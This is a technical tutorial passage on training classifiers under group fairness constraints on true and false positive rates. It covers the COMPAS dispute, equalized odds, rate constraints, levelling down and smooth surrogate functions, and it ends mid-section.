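# Training Classifiers under Group Fairness Constraints on True and False Positive Rates

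## Groups, error rates and the fairness criteria built on them

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and to refuse. Developers usually fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know, aiming for the fewest mistakes overall. The classifier can still make far more mistakes about one group of people than about another. One response is to train it under group fairness constraints, where the developer still aims for few mistakes but also limits how much certain error rates may differ between groups, such as women and men.

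Most classifiers reach a decision in two steps. A model, which may be anything from a weighted sum to a neural network, takes the recorded facts about a person, x, and returns a real number f(x), the score. The classifier then accepts the person if the score is above zero and rejects the person otherwise. (Any other cut-off comes to the same thing, since subtracting it from every score moves it to zero.)

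Each person also has a true label, which in lending is positive if the borrower repaid the loan and negative if they defaulted. Accepting a positive gives a true positive, and rejecting one gives a false negative. Accepting a negative gives a false positive, and rejecting one gives a true negative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it accepts. The false negative rate is one minus the TPR. Because each rate is calculated only from people with one true label, a group with few positives can have the same TPR as a group with many.

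"Accept" is used neutrally here for a positive decision, which may help or harm the person. A creditworthy loan applicant wants to be accepted, so the error that harms them is a false negative. When a court uses a risk score, the positive decision is a high-risk flag, so the error that harms the person being scored is a false positive.

### The COMPAS dispute

Unequal error rates became a public issue in May 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias* that software used in courts to predict future crime was biased against Black defendants. The software, Northpointe's COMPAS, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's accompanying analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, covered 7,214 people scored in Broward County, Florida, and counted every score above 4 as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants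 with no new arrest within two years, an FPR of 44.9 percent, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, an FPR of 23.5 percent. Among people who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had given a low score to more of the white defendants (47.7 percent) than the Black defendants (28.0 percent).

Northpointe responded with a different measure, the share of flagged defendants who were later arrested again. It was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so a flag meant roughly the same thing in both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, without endorsing the product. They found rearrest rates of 29 percent for white and 35 percent for Black defendants in the low-risk band, 53 and 56 percent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 percent in the high band. They argued that a difference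 between groups in average scores is not evidence of a biased test when the groups' rearrest rates also differ.

The case for caring about error rates anyway rests on what happens to the people misjudged. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considered a policy that gives flagged defendants a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties then equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference between the groups' FPRs. If a flag added twelve months, the COMPAS figures would give Black defendants who did not reoffend about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. Differences in criminal history account for only part of the gap in FPRs. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and severity of charge, Chouldechova still found the odds of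 a false flag 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, compared with 2.6 times before the adjustment. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make the moral point that the negatives in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

Later work found two faults in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced a processing error that had inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorted the predictive values but barely changed the FPR and the false negative rate, which depend little on the relative number of reoffenders. The second fault is harder to fix. The labels record arrests, and, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, no reliable data exist on who commits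 crimes. Chouldechova had raised the same worry, citing FBI statistics in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, some people counted as false positives in the less-policed group did reoffend, and equalizing the measured rates may not equalize the actual ones. No constraint on TPR or FPR can correct for this by itself, since both rates are calculated as if the labels were correct.

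### A running example

In an invented example, group A has 100 people, 50 positive and 50 negative, and the classifier accepts 40 of the positives and 10 of the negatives. Group B also has 100 people, 20 positive and 80 negative, and the classifier accepts 12 of the positives and 8 of the negatives. It makes 20 mistakes in group A and 16 in group B, so its overall error is 36 out of 200, or 18 percent.

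| | Group A | Group B | Difference (A − B) | Ratio (B / A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 40/50 = 0.8 | 12/20 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| FPR | 10/50 = 0.2 | 8/80 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 50/100 = 0.5 | 20/100 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Group B has slightly higher overall accuracy, but the classifier rejects positives in group B twice as often as positives in group A (0.4 against 0.2). The disparity in TPRs is larger than the disparity in FPRs when measured by difference, but smaller when measured by ratio. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Group B's TPR is 0.75 times group A's, while its false negative rate is twice group A's, although the difference is 0.2 in both cases.

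Ratios are popular largely because of American employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most-favored group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 40 percent of group A's, far below that threshold. Training methods more often use differences, and "rate gap" here means the difference between two groups in one of these rates, computed from actual decisions.

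### Equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity

The two criteria that most constrained training aims at come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Ŷ = 1 for acceptance, Y for the true label and G for the group. Equalized odds requires that Ŷ be independent of G once Y is fixed, which for yes-or-no decisions means

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y) for y = 1 and for y = 0.

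The case y = 1 makes the TPRs equal, and the case y = 0 makes the FPRs equal. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. Hardt and colleagues meant it for settings where the positive label is the advantaged one. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The criterion does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. In practice, developers allow a small gap between groups in these rates, called the slack.

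The running example violates both criteria. If its decisions in group A stayed the same, the classifier would have to accept 16 of group B's 20 positives, four more than it does now, to satisfy equal opportunity. To satisfy equalized odds, it would also have to make eight more false positives in group B, raising that group's FPR to 0.2. Equalized odds permits matching a rate by making more mistakes, which looks perverse. Even accepting everyone or rejecting everyone satisfies it, so the criterion is useful only when combined with a requirement that the classifier make few errors.

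Demographic parity, the older and simpler criterion, requires the same acceptance rate in every group regardless of the labels, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. They also objected that it rules out the perfect classifier whenever the groups contain different shares of positives. In the example, a perfect classifier would accept 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, an acceptance gap of 0.3, although it would satisfy equalized odds exactly. Chouldechova thought demographic parity suited hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but was hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

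### Why the criteria conflict

Equal error rates clash with the standard on which Northpointe relied, equal predictive values, whenever the base rate, the share of positives, differs between groups. Chouldechova showed this with an identity that holds within any group. With p for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value (the share of accepted people who are truly positive), it reads

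FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Two groups with the same PPV and TPR but different base rates must therefore have different FPRs, unless the classifier makes no false positives or finds no positives. In the example, the PPV is 40/50 = 0.8 in group A and 12/20 = 0.6 in group B. If group B had group A's error rates, the classifier would accept 16 positives and 16 negatives in group B, and the PPV there would fall to 0.5. If group B instead had group A's PPV and TPR, the identity gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, a quarter of group A's. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding result for scores used as probabilities. They required that a score of, say, 0.7 mean a 70 percent chance in each group, that the average score among positives be the same in both groups, and that the average score among negatives also be the same. All three conditions can hold only if prediction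 is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is close to true.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a related reason. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their acceptance rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). With group A's rates in both groups, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Only a classifier whose TPR equals its FPR, and which therefore accepts positives and negatives equally often, can close this gap. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that meeting both criteria under unequal base rates amounts to random selection. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further and show that, whenever the groups' data differ, satisfying any finite list of criteria leaves some other criterion violated.

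These results prove that equalizing error rates requires giving up something else, though they are sometimes read as proof that it is impossible. In the COMPAS data, about 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova calculated that holding the predictive values equal while lowering the Black FPR to the white level would mean missing roughly 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting the predictive values differ does much less harm. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants while staying at 59 percent for white ones. Which equality to give up depends on the decision being made. Srebro, who favors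 equal error rates, told ProPublica that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

### Three places to intervene, and the difficulty with training

A developer can apply a chosen fairness criterion at three points, which *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) calls pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing changes the training data, which can give a false appearance of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study in which resampling the data to equalize base rates seemed to produce parity, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10 percent. Post-processing changes the trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually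 through group-specific thresholds. In-processing includes the criterion in training itself, so training can find a different scoring rule with both few errors and small gaps between groups.

The obstacle is that the rates are counts. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent: the program computes how the quantity of interest would change if each parameter of the model moved slightly, and then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that improves it. Group B's TPR, as a function of the parameters, is

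TPR = (1/20) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) > 0],

where the sum runs over the group's 20 positives and the indicator 1[·] is one when the condition holds and zero when it fails. Suppose that the best-placed of the eight rejected positives has a score of −0.03. A change in the model that raises every score by 0.01 brings this person closer to acceptance, but the count stays at 12 and the TPR at 0.6. A change of 0.04 carries the person over the line, and the TPR jumps to 0.65. Between jumps the function is flat, so its gradient is zero at almost every setting of the parameters; at the jumps it has no gradient at all.

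A rate gap is the difference between two such step functions, so it is also flat between jumps. Adding the gap to the training loss as a penalty does not help, because its gradient there is zero whatever the penalty's weight. More data does not help either. With 20,000 positives instead of 20, the jumps shrink to 0.00005, but the function is still flat between them. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, identify this as the reason gradient methods cannot work directly on such constraints.

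Ordinary training has the same difficulty, since the number of mistakes is also a count. The standard solution is to minimize a smoother function of the scores, such as the logistic loss, which falls steadily as a positive's score rises and so decreases when the score moves from −0.03 to −0.02. A constraint on a rate gap also needs a smoother substitute, but if the substitute responds to that move, it shows a change in group B's TPR even though the classifier has accepted nobody new.

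## Turning a fairness criterion into a training constraint

Before replacing any counts, a developer has to write the limit itself in a form that a training program can use. One form covers most of the criteria in circulation. Take any subset D of the training data, such as the positives in group A, and write acc(D) for the share of D that the classifier accepts and rej(D) for the share that it rejects. A rate constraint puts a ceiling on a weighted sum of such shares:

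Σₖ [αₖ acc(Dₖ) + βₖ rej(Dₖ)] ≤ κ.

The developer chooses the subsets Dₖ, the weights αₖ and βₖ, and the limit κ. The program looks for the model with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy every constraint.

Most of the work lies in choosing the subsets. Let A₁ and A₀ stand for the positives and negatives in group A, and B₁ and B₀ for those in group B. Group A's TPR is then acc(A₁) and its FPR is acc(A₀). To keep group A's TPR from exceeding group B's by more than 0.05, the developer requires acc(A₁) − acc(B₁) ≤ 0.05. Since the classifier rejects everyone it does not accept, acc(B₁) equals 1 − rej(B₁), and the same constraint becomes

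acc(A₁) + rej(B₁) ≤ 1.05.

In the running example, the left side is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is 0.15 over the limit. The same step turns any weighted sum of rates into one without negative weights. This helps when surrogates replace the rates, because if every weight is non-negative, surrogates at least as large as the rates can only make the constraint stricter.

Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, proposed this form for linear classifiers. Besides enforcing fairness, the constraints could hold a catalog mailing to 10 percent of customers, keep a new model's decisions close to those of the model it replaces, or force correct answers on a few cases that would be embarrassing to get wrong. Two years later, Cotter and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear models, renamed the constraints "rate constraints", and acknowledged that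 the original algorithm was slow and hard to scale beyond a handful of constraints. The form has changed little since. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, generalized it to more than two classes and combined it with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data. As in the earlier work, the developer states the largest permitted disparity directly. With a fixed penalty in the loss, the developer would have to find the weight that produces that disparity by trial and error.

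Demographic parity compares predictions across whole groups without using true labels, so a developer can impose it on unlabeled data, which is often cheap and plentiful. Constraints on TPR and FPR need the true labels. Cotter and colleagues consider these constraints most compelling when the developer believes the data were sampled and labeled fairly. The arrest records behind COMPAS do not clearly meet that condition.

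### How many constraints

Equal opportunity with a slack of 0.05 takes two constraints when there are two groups, because either group might have the higher TPR:

acc(A₁) − acc(B₁) ≤ 0.05 and acc(B₁) − acc(A₁) ≤ 0.05.

Equalized odds adds the same pair of constraints for the negatives, using A₀ and B₀, for a total of four. The running example violates two of them because group A has both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate.

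With K groups, the developer can compare each group's rate with every other group's or with the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues use the overall rate for both criteria, so equal opportunity requires acc(Dₖ₁) = acc(D₁) for every group k, where D₁ contains all the positives and Dₖ₁ those in group k. Allowing some slack turns each equality into two inequalities.

| Criterion and comparison | 2 groups | K groups | 10 groups |
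|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, pairwise | 2 | K(K − 1) | 90 |
| Equal opportunity, against the overall rate | 4 | 2K | 20 |
| Equalized odds, pairwise | 4 | 2K(K − 1) | 180 |
| Equalized odds, against the overall rate | 8 | 4K | 40 |

The number of pairwise constraints grows with the square of the number of groups, and with more than three groups it exceeds the number needed to compare each group with the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues also prefer constraints that involve larger subsets, because small subsets raise the risk of overfitting and degenerate solutions. The overall rate uses data from every group, while a pairwise constraint may compare two small groups.

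However, the same slack allows a larger gap between groups when it limits each group's distance from the overall rate than when it limits pairwise differences. The overall TPR in the running example is 52/70, or about 0.743. Group A supplies 50 of the 70 positives, so its TPR is only 0.057 above the overall rate, while group B's is 0.143 below. With two groups, group B's distance from the overall rate is the gap between the groups times group A's share of the positives. A limit of 0.05 on that distance therefore allows a gap of 0.05 × 70/50 = 0.07. With more groups, one may be 0.05 above the overall rate and another 0.05 below it, a gap of 0.1. A developer who has promised that no two groups will differ by more than 0.05 has to use pairwise limits or halve the slack.

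Yaghini and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it. For demographic parity, they need one constraint for each combination of group and predicted class, which makes 2K constraints for K groups and two classes. Their experiments used up to 18. This comparison is stricter than comparing each group with the overall average, especially for large groups, because a group that makes up most of the data largely determines that average and so cannot differ much from it.

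### Additive and multiplicative slack

The constraints so far use additive slack, a fixed number of percentage points by which two rates may differ. Multiplicative slack instead caps one rate at a fixed multiple of the other. A developer might require that no group's FPR exceed 125 percent of the overall FPR. Cotter and colleagues use this limit to illustrate a perverse incentive, because raising the overall FPR loosens the limit.

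The running example has 18 false positives among 130 negatives, an overall FPR of 13.8 percent, so the cap is 17.3 percent and group A exceeds it at 20 percent. The classifier could comply by making three fewer false positives in group A. That group's FPR would fall to 7/50, or 14 percent, and the cap would fall to 14.4 percent. But the classifier could also comply by making three more false positives in group B. The overall FPR would then rise to 21/130, or 16.2 percent, and the cap to 20.2 percent, just above group A's unchanged rate. Training may well produce this second, worse solution, because accepting more people in group B probably adds some true positives, while accepting fewer in group A probably loses some.

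Additive slack weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose the limit were 3.5 percentage points above the overall FPR, which gives almost the same cap at the start. Extra false positives in group B could still raise the cap enough, but it would take four of them instead of three. An additive limit also permits the same excess at every overall FPR, while the excess permitted by the multiplicative rule grows from 2.5 points at an overall FPR of 10 percent to 10 points at 40 percent. Once the overall FPR reaches 80 percent, the multiplicative cap is 100 percent and excludes nothing.

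Cotter and colleagues report from experience, not a controlled comparison, that additive slack more often leads to reasonable solutions. But it can allow large relative differences when errors are rare. Two groups with FPRs of 1 and 5 percent satisfy an additive limit of 5 points, although the error is five times as likely in one group. A developer who cares about relative risk would have to choose a much smaller additive slack or accept the drawbacks of a ratio.

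### The four-fifths rule as a linear constraint

The four-fifths rule, on which many ratio limits are based, may soon lose its official backing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in autumn 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

A ratio of two rates is not a weighted sum, but a fixed limit on the ratio can become one. If group B's acceptance rate must be at least 0.8 times group A's, multiplying both sides by group A's rate gives acc(B) ≥ 0.8 acc(A), or

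0.8 acc(A) + rej(B) ≤ 1.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. To satisfy the constraint without changing group A, the classifier would have to accept 40 people in group B, twice as many as now. At least 20 of them would be false positives, because the group has only 20 positives. The same step works for a TPR ratio, where the left side is 0.64 + 0.4 = 1.04 and accepting one more positive in group B is enough to satisfy the constraint. With more than two groups, the developer doesn't know before training which will be the most favored, and so writes the constraint for every ordered pair.

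Goh and colleagues tested such ratio limits, including 0.8, on the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and about six times as many men as women in the data do. They compared these limits with a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the difference between the groups' average scores. Classifiers trained with the ratio limits made fewer errors at any given ratio of acceptance rates, and they reached ratios that the other method could not reach at any setting. The ratio parameter was also easier to choose, because it tracked the classifier's ratio on test data. A limit on average scores does not translate directly into a ratio of acceptance rates, because two groups with the same average score can have very different shares of people above zero.

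### Why precision is harder

The TPR is a ratio, but its denominator is fixed, since group B has 20 positives whatever the model does. The denominator of the positive predictive value (precision) is the number of people accepted, which changes with the model.

A fixed floor on precision still becomes linear. If 90 percent of the people accepted in group A must be positives, then TP ≥ 0.9 (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the counts of true and false positives, and rearranging gives

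0.9 FP − 0.1 TP ≤ 0.

The classifier in the running example has 40 true and 10 false positives in group A, so its precision is 0.8 and the left side is 9 − 4 = 5. A classifier with 4 true and 6 false positives would also give 5, but its precision would be 0.4. The size of the violation is therefore a poor measure of how far precision falls short. This matters because training rarely satisfies a constraint exactly. If a TPR constraint is violated by 0.01, the TPR is off by one percentage point, but a violation of a given size in the precision constraint can correspond to very different shortfalls in precision.

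Another problem arises when a classifier decides partly by chance. Some training methods, including one version of the method of Goh and colleagues, produce such classifiers, which satisfy their constraints only on average. Suppose that, on a small set of people, one of these classifiers is equally likely to accept nine positives and no negatives, or no positives and one negative. Its average precision is 0.5. But its average counts are 4.5 true positives among 5 acceptances, a ratio of 0.9, so it satisfies the linear constraint. The TPR has no such discrepancy because its denominator, the number of positives, is the same in every outcome.

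Equal precision in two groups, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, cannot be written as a rate constraint. Multiplying out the denominators gives TP in A × FP in B = TP in B × FP in A. In the example, the left side is 40 × 8 = 320 and the right side is 12 × 10 = 120. Each side is a product of rates, which cannot be written as a weighted sum of rates. The closest linear substitute is to require the same minimum precision in both groups, but their precisions may still differ above that minimum.

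### Levelling down

An equality constraint limits the difference between two rates but not the rates themselves. In the running example, the classifier can achieve equal opportunity by accepting four more of group B's positives. It can also do so by rejecting ten more of group A's positives, which lowers group A's TPR to group B's 0.6 and helps nobody in group B. Rejecting all 200 people also satisfies the constraint, because both TPRs are then 0.

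Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for lowering a better-off group's rate without raising the worse-off group's. They illustrate it with an imagined system for predicting lung cancer that has a lower TPR for Black patients than for white ones. The developers can first flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but adds some false alarms, until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients' cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

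They attribute this to developers asking for equality and then choosing the most accurate model that provides it. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the model is least certain, and both groups contain such cases. If only the worse-off group's rate is raised, its uncertain cases soon run out, and the classifier has to accept people it is fairly confident are negatives. Closing part of the gap by rejecting uncertain cases in the better-off group loses less accuracy.

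To illustrate the effect in the running example with invented numbers, suppose that as the classifier becomes more lenient in group B, the next four positives it accepts come with 1, 2, 3 and 5 additional negatives, respectively. As it becomes stricter in group A, it drops 4 negatives along with the first five positives, and 2 more along with the next five.

| Change | TPR in A | TPR in B | Mistakes |
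|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Raise B only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 43 |
| Lower A only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Raise B and lower A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 38 |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Moving both groups to a TPR of 0.7 produces the fewest errors of the options that equalize the TPRs, so a program that minimizes error under an equality constraint would choose it. The classifier then accepts two more positives in group B and five fewer in group A, even though the gain in group B did not require the loss in group A.

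Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits. They ran the quick-start example from one of them, Fairlearn, on the Adult data, allowing deeper decision trees so that the model could treat the groups differently. Whether they equalized acceptance rates, TPRs or true negative rates (one minus the FPR), the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. A method in IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect on German credit data. These runs show how common the pattern is but, as Mittelstadt and colleagues concede, not whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which the result was sometimes worse than levelling down, because most fairness methods narrowed the TPR gap while lowering the average TPR of every group. Such a result would look like a success if only the gap were reported,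 which is a good reason to publish each group's rates as well.

The moral objection, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection, is older than machine learning. If equality is all that matters, then making everyone equally badly off is an improvement, even if everyone was better off before. The objection applies to few egalitarians, because most of them also value welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness constraints nonetheless by default build in the view that only equality matters, because they measure differences and not welfare. They compare the result to the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them.

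They also consider what could justify levelling down. It may remove an entrenched advantage, as when a college cuts generous funding for men's sports because it cannot afford to match it for women's. It may also serve as a protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until a court settled whether same-sex couples could have them. Both defenses require the loss to serve a further goal. Developers who equalize error rates seldom name such a goal, and it is hard to see what it would be in cancer screening, since detecting a white patient's tumor does not use up anything a Black patient needs.

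### A minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of comparing groups. A minimum TPR of 0.7 is the constraint rej(Dₖ₁) ≤ 0.3 for every group k, so K groups need only K constraints. Lowering a better-off group's TPR does not help satisfy these constraints.

In the running example, group A already meets that floor. Group B needs two more true positives, which bring three more false positives, so the total rises from 36 mistakes to 37. That is one fewer than under equality at 0.7. Group B does equally well under both constraints, but the floor lets group A keep its TPR of 0.8, which leaves a gap of 0.1. A floor of 0.8 would close the gap, but with 43 mistakes, compared with 38 for the most accurate form of equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that levelling up is typically less accurate at a given level of equality.

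Their tests on the Adult data followed the same pattern. When they enforced demographic parity, the acceptance rate for men fell. When they instead raised a floor on every group's acceptance rate, the rate for women climbed until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. Accuracy dropped sharply at high floors because more than 75 percent of the people in the data are negatives. The tests adjusted group-specific thresholds on an already trained model and measured the results on its training data, so they show what kind of solution a floor produces but not how well it holds for new people. Before the 2023 paper, Cotter and colleagues had included minimum acceptance rates and minimum accuracy among their rate constraints, reasoning that some groups are harder to classify than others and that forcing them to match may be possible only with a degenerate classifier.

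A floor on the TPR is not enough on its own, because accepting everyone gives every group a TPR of 1. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) asks why one should then use machine learning at all. Part of its answer is that harms are rarely one-sided, since a borrower who cannot repay is also worse off for getting the loan. A ceiling on each group's FPR rules out accepting everyone, but it may be impossible to meet both limits. With the invented numbers above, a TPR of 0.8 in group B comes with 19 false positives among 80 negatives, an FPR of 0.24. If the developer also wants every group's FPR to stay below 0.2, no threshold on the present scores meets both limits, and group B needs a better model or better data. An equality constraint would have hidden this problem by letting group A's TPR fall.

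A floor can also require fewer approvals in group A when loans are scarce. Suppose the lender can fund only 70 loans, the number the classifier now approves. Under a floor of 0.7, the classifier would approve 25 people in group B instead of 20, for a total of 75, so the lender would have to cut five approvals in group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this kind of reduction because group B could not gain without it.

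## Smooth and convex replacements for counted rates

Whether a developer limits a gap, limits a ratio or sets a floor, training methods replace the step 1[f(x) > 0] in the counted rates with a surrogate φ(f(x)), a function that changes gradually with the score, and average it over a group just as they would average the step. For equal opportunity, the limit on the TPR gap becomes

|avg(φ, A₁) − avg(φ, B₁)| ≤ c,

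where avg(φ, D) is the average of φ(f(x)) over the subset D. A limit on the FPR gap has the same form with A₀ and B₀.

The functions that researchers have proposed for φ differ in how closely they approximate the step and how hard they make the training problem. We can compare them on a made-up example in which group A has four positives with scores 3, 1, −1 and −1, and group B has four positives that each score 0.5. The classifier accepts two of group A's positives and all of group B's, so the TPRs are 0.5 and 1, and the TPR gap (A − B) is −0.5.

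### Comparing average scores

The simplest surrogate is the score itself, φ(t) = t, which turns the constraint into a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores. In the example, one very high score in group A offsets the low scores of its two rejected positives, so both averages are 0.5. The linear gap is then 0 and satisfies any limit, even though the classifier rejects half of group A's positives and none of group B's.

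Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, arrived at this surrogate through covariance. (Theirs is the method against which Goh and colleagues tested their ratio limits.) With z = 1 for members of group A, z = 0 for members of group B and z̄ for the average of z, they required

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ) ≤ c.

The middle term equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the groups' average scores, so the two formulations differ only by a constant factor that depends on the group sizes. In the running example, 50 of the 70 positives belong to group A, so the factor is 5/7 × 2/7, or about 0.204. A covariance limit of 0.05 therefore allows the average scores to differ by up to about 0.245. Zafar and colleagues computed the covariance over everyone, as a proxy for equal acceptance rates. Restricting the sum to positives gives the version for equal opportunity.

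The linear surrogate became popular because it is easy to use. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = θᵀx, the difference in average scores is θᵀ(x̄_A − x̄_B), where x̄_A and x̄_B are the groups' average feature vectors. These averages need to be calculated only once, and the constraint adds just two linear inequalities to the training problem. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem, minimizing the covariance while letting the training loss rise by at most a chosen percentage. They meant this for employers who invoke "business necessity", a defense in American discrimination law. A finer version limits the loss for chosen individuals, so that nobody whom the original model accepted becomes less likely to be accepted. Few early methods protected against levelling down in this way.

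Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, applied the linear surrogate to equal opportunity. For each positive they used the loss (1 − f(x))/2, which is 0 at a score of 1 and 1 at a score of −1, and they limited the difference between the groups' average losses. If the limit is zero, the vector of weights must be perpendicular to the difference between the two groups' average positives. Suppose a model uses two facts about each applicant, and the positives average (4, 3) in group A and (3, 5) in group B. The difference is (1, −2), so the weights must satisfy w₁ − 2w₂ = 0. Weights of 2 and 1 do so, and give the average positive in each group a weighted sum of 11. For linear models, a developer can get the same effect by transforming the data before training.

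Donini and colleagues also showed when equal average scores imply nearly equal TPRs. Their condition uses the distance between the average decision, with each decision written as +1 or −1, and the average score among each group's positives. The TPR gap can exceed the gap in average linear loss by at most half the sum of the two groups' distances. In the eight-score example, the decisions average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, while the scores average 0.5 in both. Half the sum of the distances is therefore 0.5, which equals the TPR gap that the linear surrogate misses. Donini and colleagues found small values in their experiments, but training does not keep the distances small. As Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, a developer can check them only after the model is trained, when the TPR gap can be counted directly.

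The same difference in averages can serve as a penalty. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, added it to the loss of a logistic regression in one of two forms,

|θᵀx̄| or (θᵀx̄)²,

where x̄ is the difference between the groups' average negatives for the FPR and between their average positives for the false negative rate. Both forms are convex. The absolute value has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative, and Bechavod and Ligett introduced the square to remove it. The square has a side effect: its derivative shrinks along with the difference, so the pull toward equality weakens as the averages approach each other, whereas the absolute value pulls equally hard until they meet.

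Bechavod and Ligett chose the penalty's weight by training a series of models with increasing penalty weights, starting from zero. They trained each model with the surrogate, then kept the one with the lowest sum of error and gaps, both counted from the model's actual decisions.

*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) adds one penalty term per group to a logistic regression. Each term multiplies a measure of the group's TPR disparity by the group's size and an adjustable weight. The loss remains convex, but if the weights are extremely large, it is lowest when the model predicts 0 for the reference group and 1 for all the others, far overshooting equality.

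### Why convexity is hard to keep

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If the loss and the constraints are convex, a model that can't be improved by small changes within the constraints is the best model they allow. The logistic loss of a linear model is convex, so training it without constraints has this guarantee, but adding a non-convex constraint removes it.

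The step is not convex, but convex functions can bound it from above. For example, the hinge max(0, t + 1) is always at least as large as the step. Its mirror image, max(0, 1 − t), is always at least as large as the step that counts rejections. A minimum TPR for a group therefore has a convex version, which requires the average of max(0, 1 − t) over the group's positives to be at most, say, 0.3.

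A rate gap causes trouble because it subtracts one group's average from another's, and a convex function minus a convex function need not be convex. Take a model with a single parameter θ that gives a positive in group A the score θ and a positive in group B the score 2θ. The hinge version of the gap is

max(0, θ + 1) − max(0, 2θ + 1).

This equals 0 at θ = −1 and θ = 0, but 0.5 halfway between them. If the developer caps it at 0.05, the permitted values of θ form two separate pieces, one below −0.95 and one above −0.05. A program that starts in one piece may never reach a better model in the other.

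The linear surrogate avoids this problem because the difference of two linear functions is linear, and its absolute value and square are both convex. This works only if the score is linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression and support vector machines. In a neural network, neither the loss nor the difference in average scores is convex, so a developer can choose φ for how closely it approximates the step function.

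### Counting only the shortfall

High scores offset rejections under the linear surrogate. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, which dealt with unequal error rates, prevented this by using

φ(t) = min(0, t)

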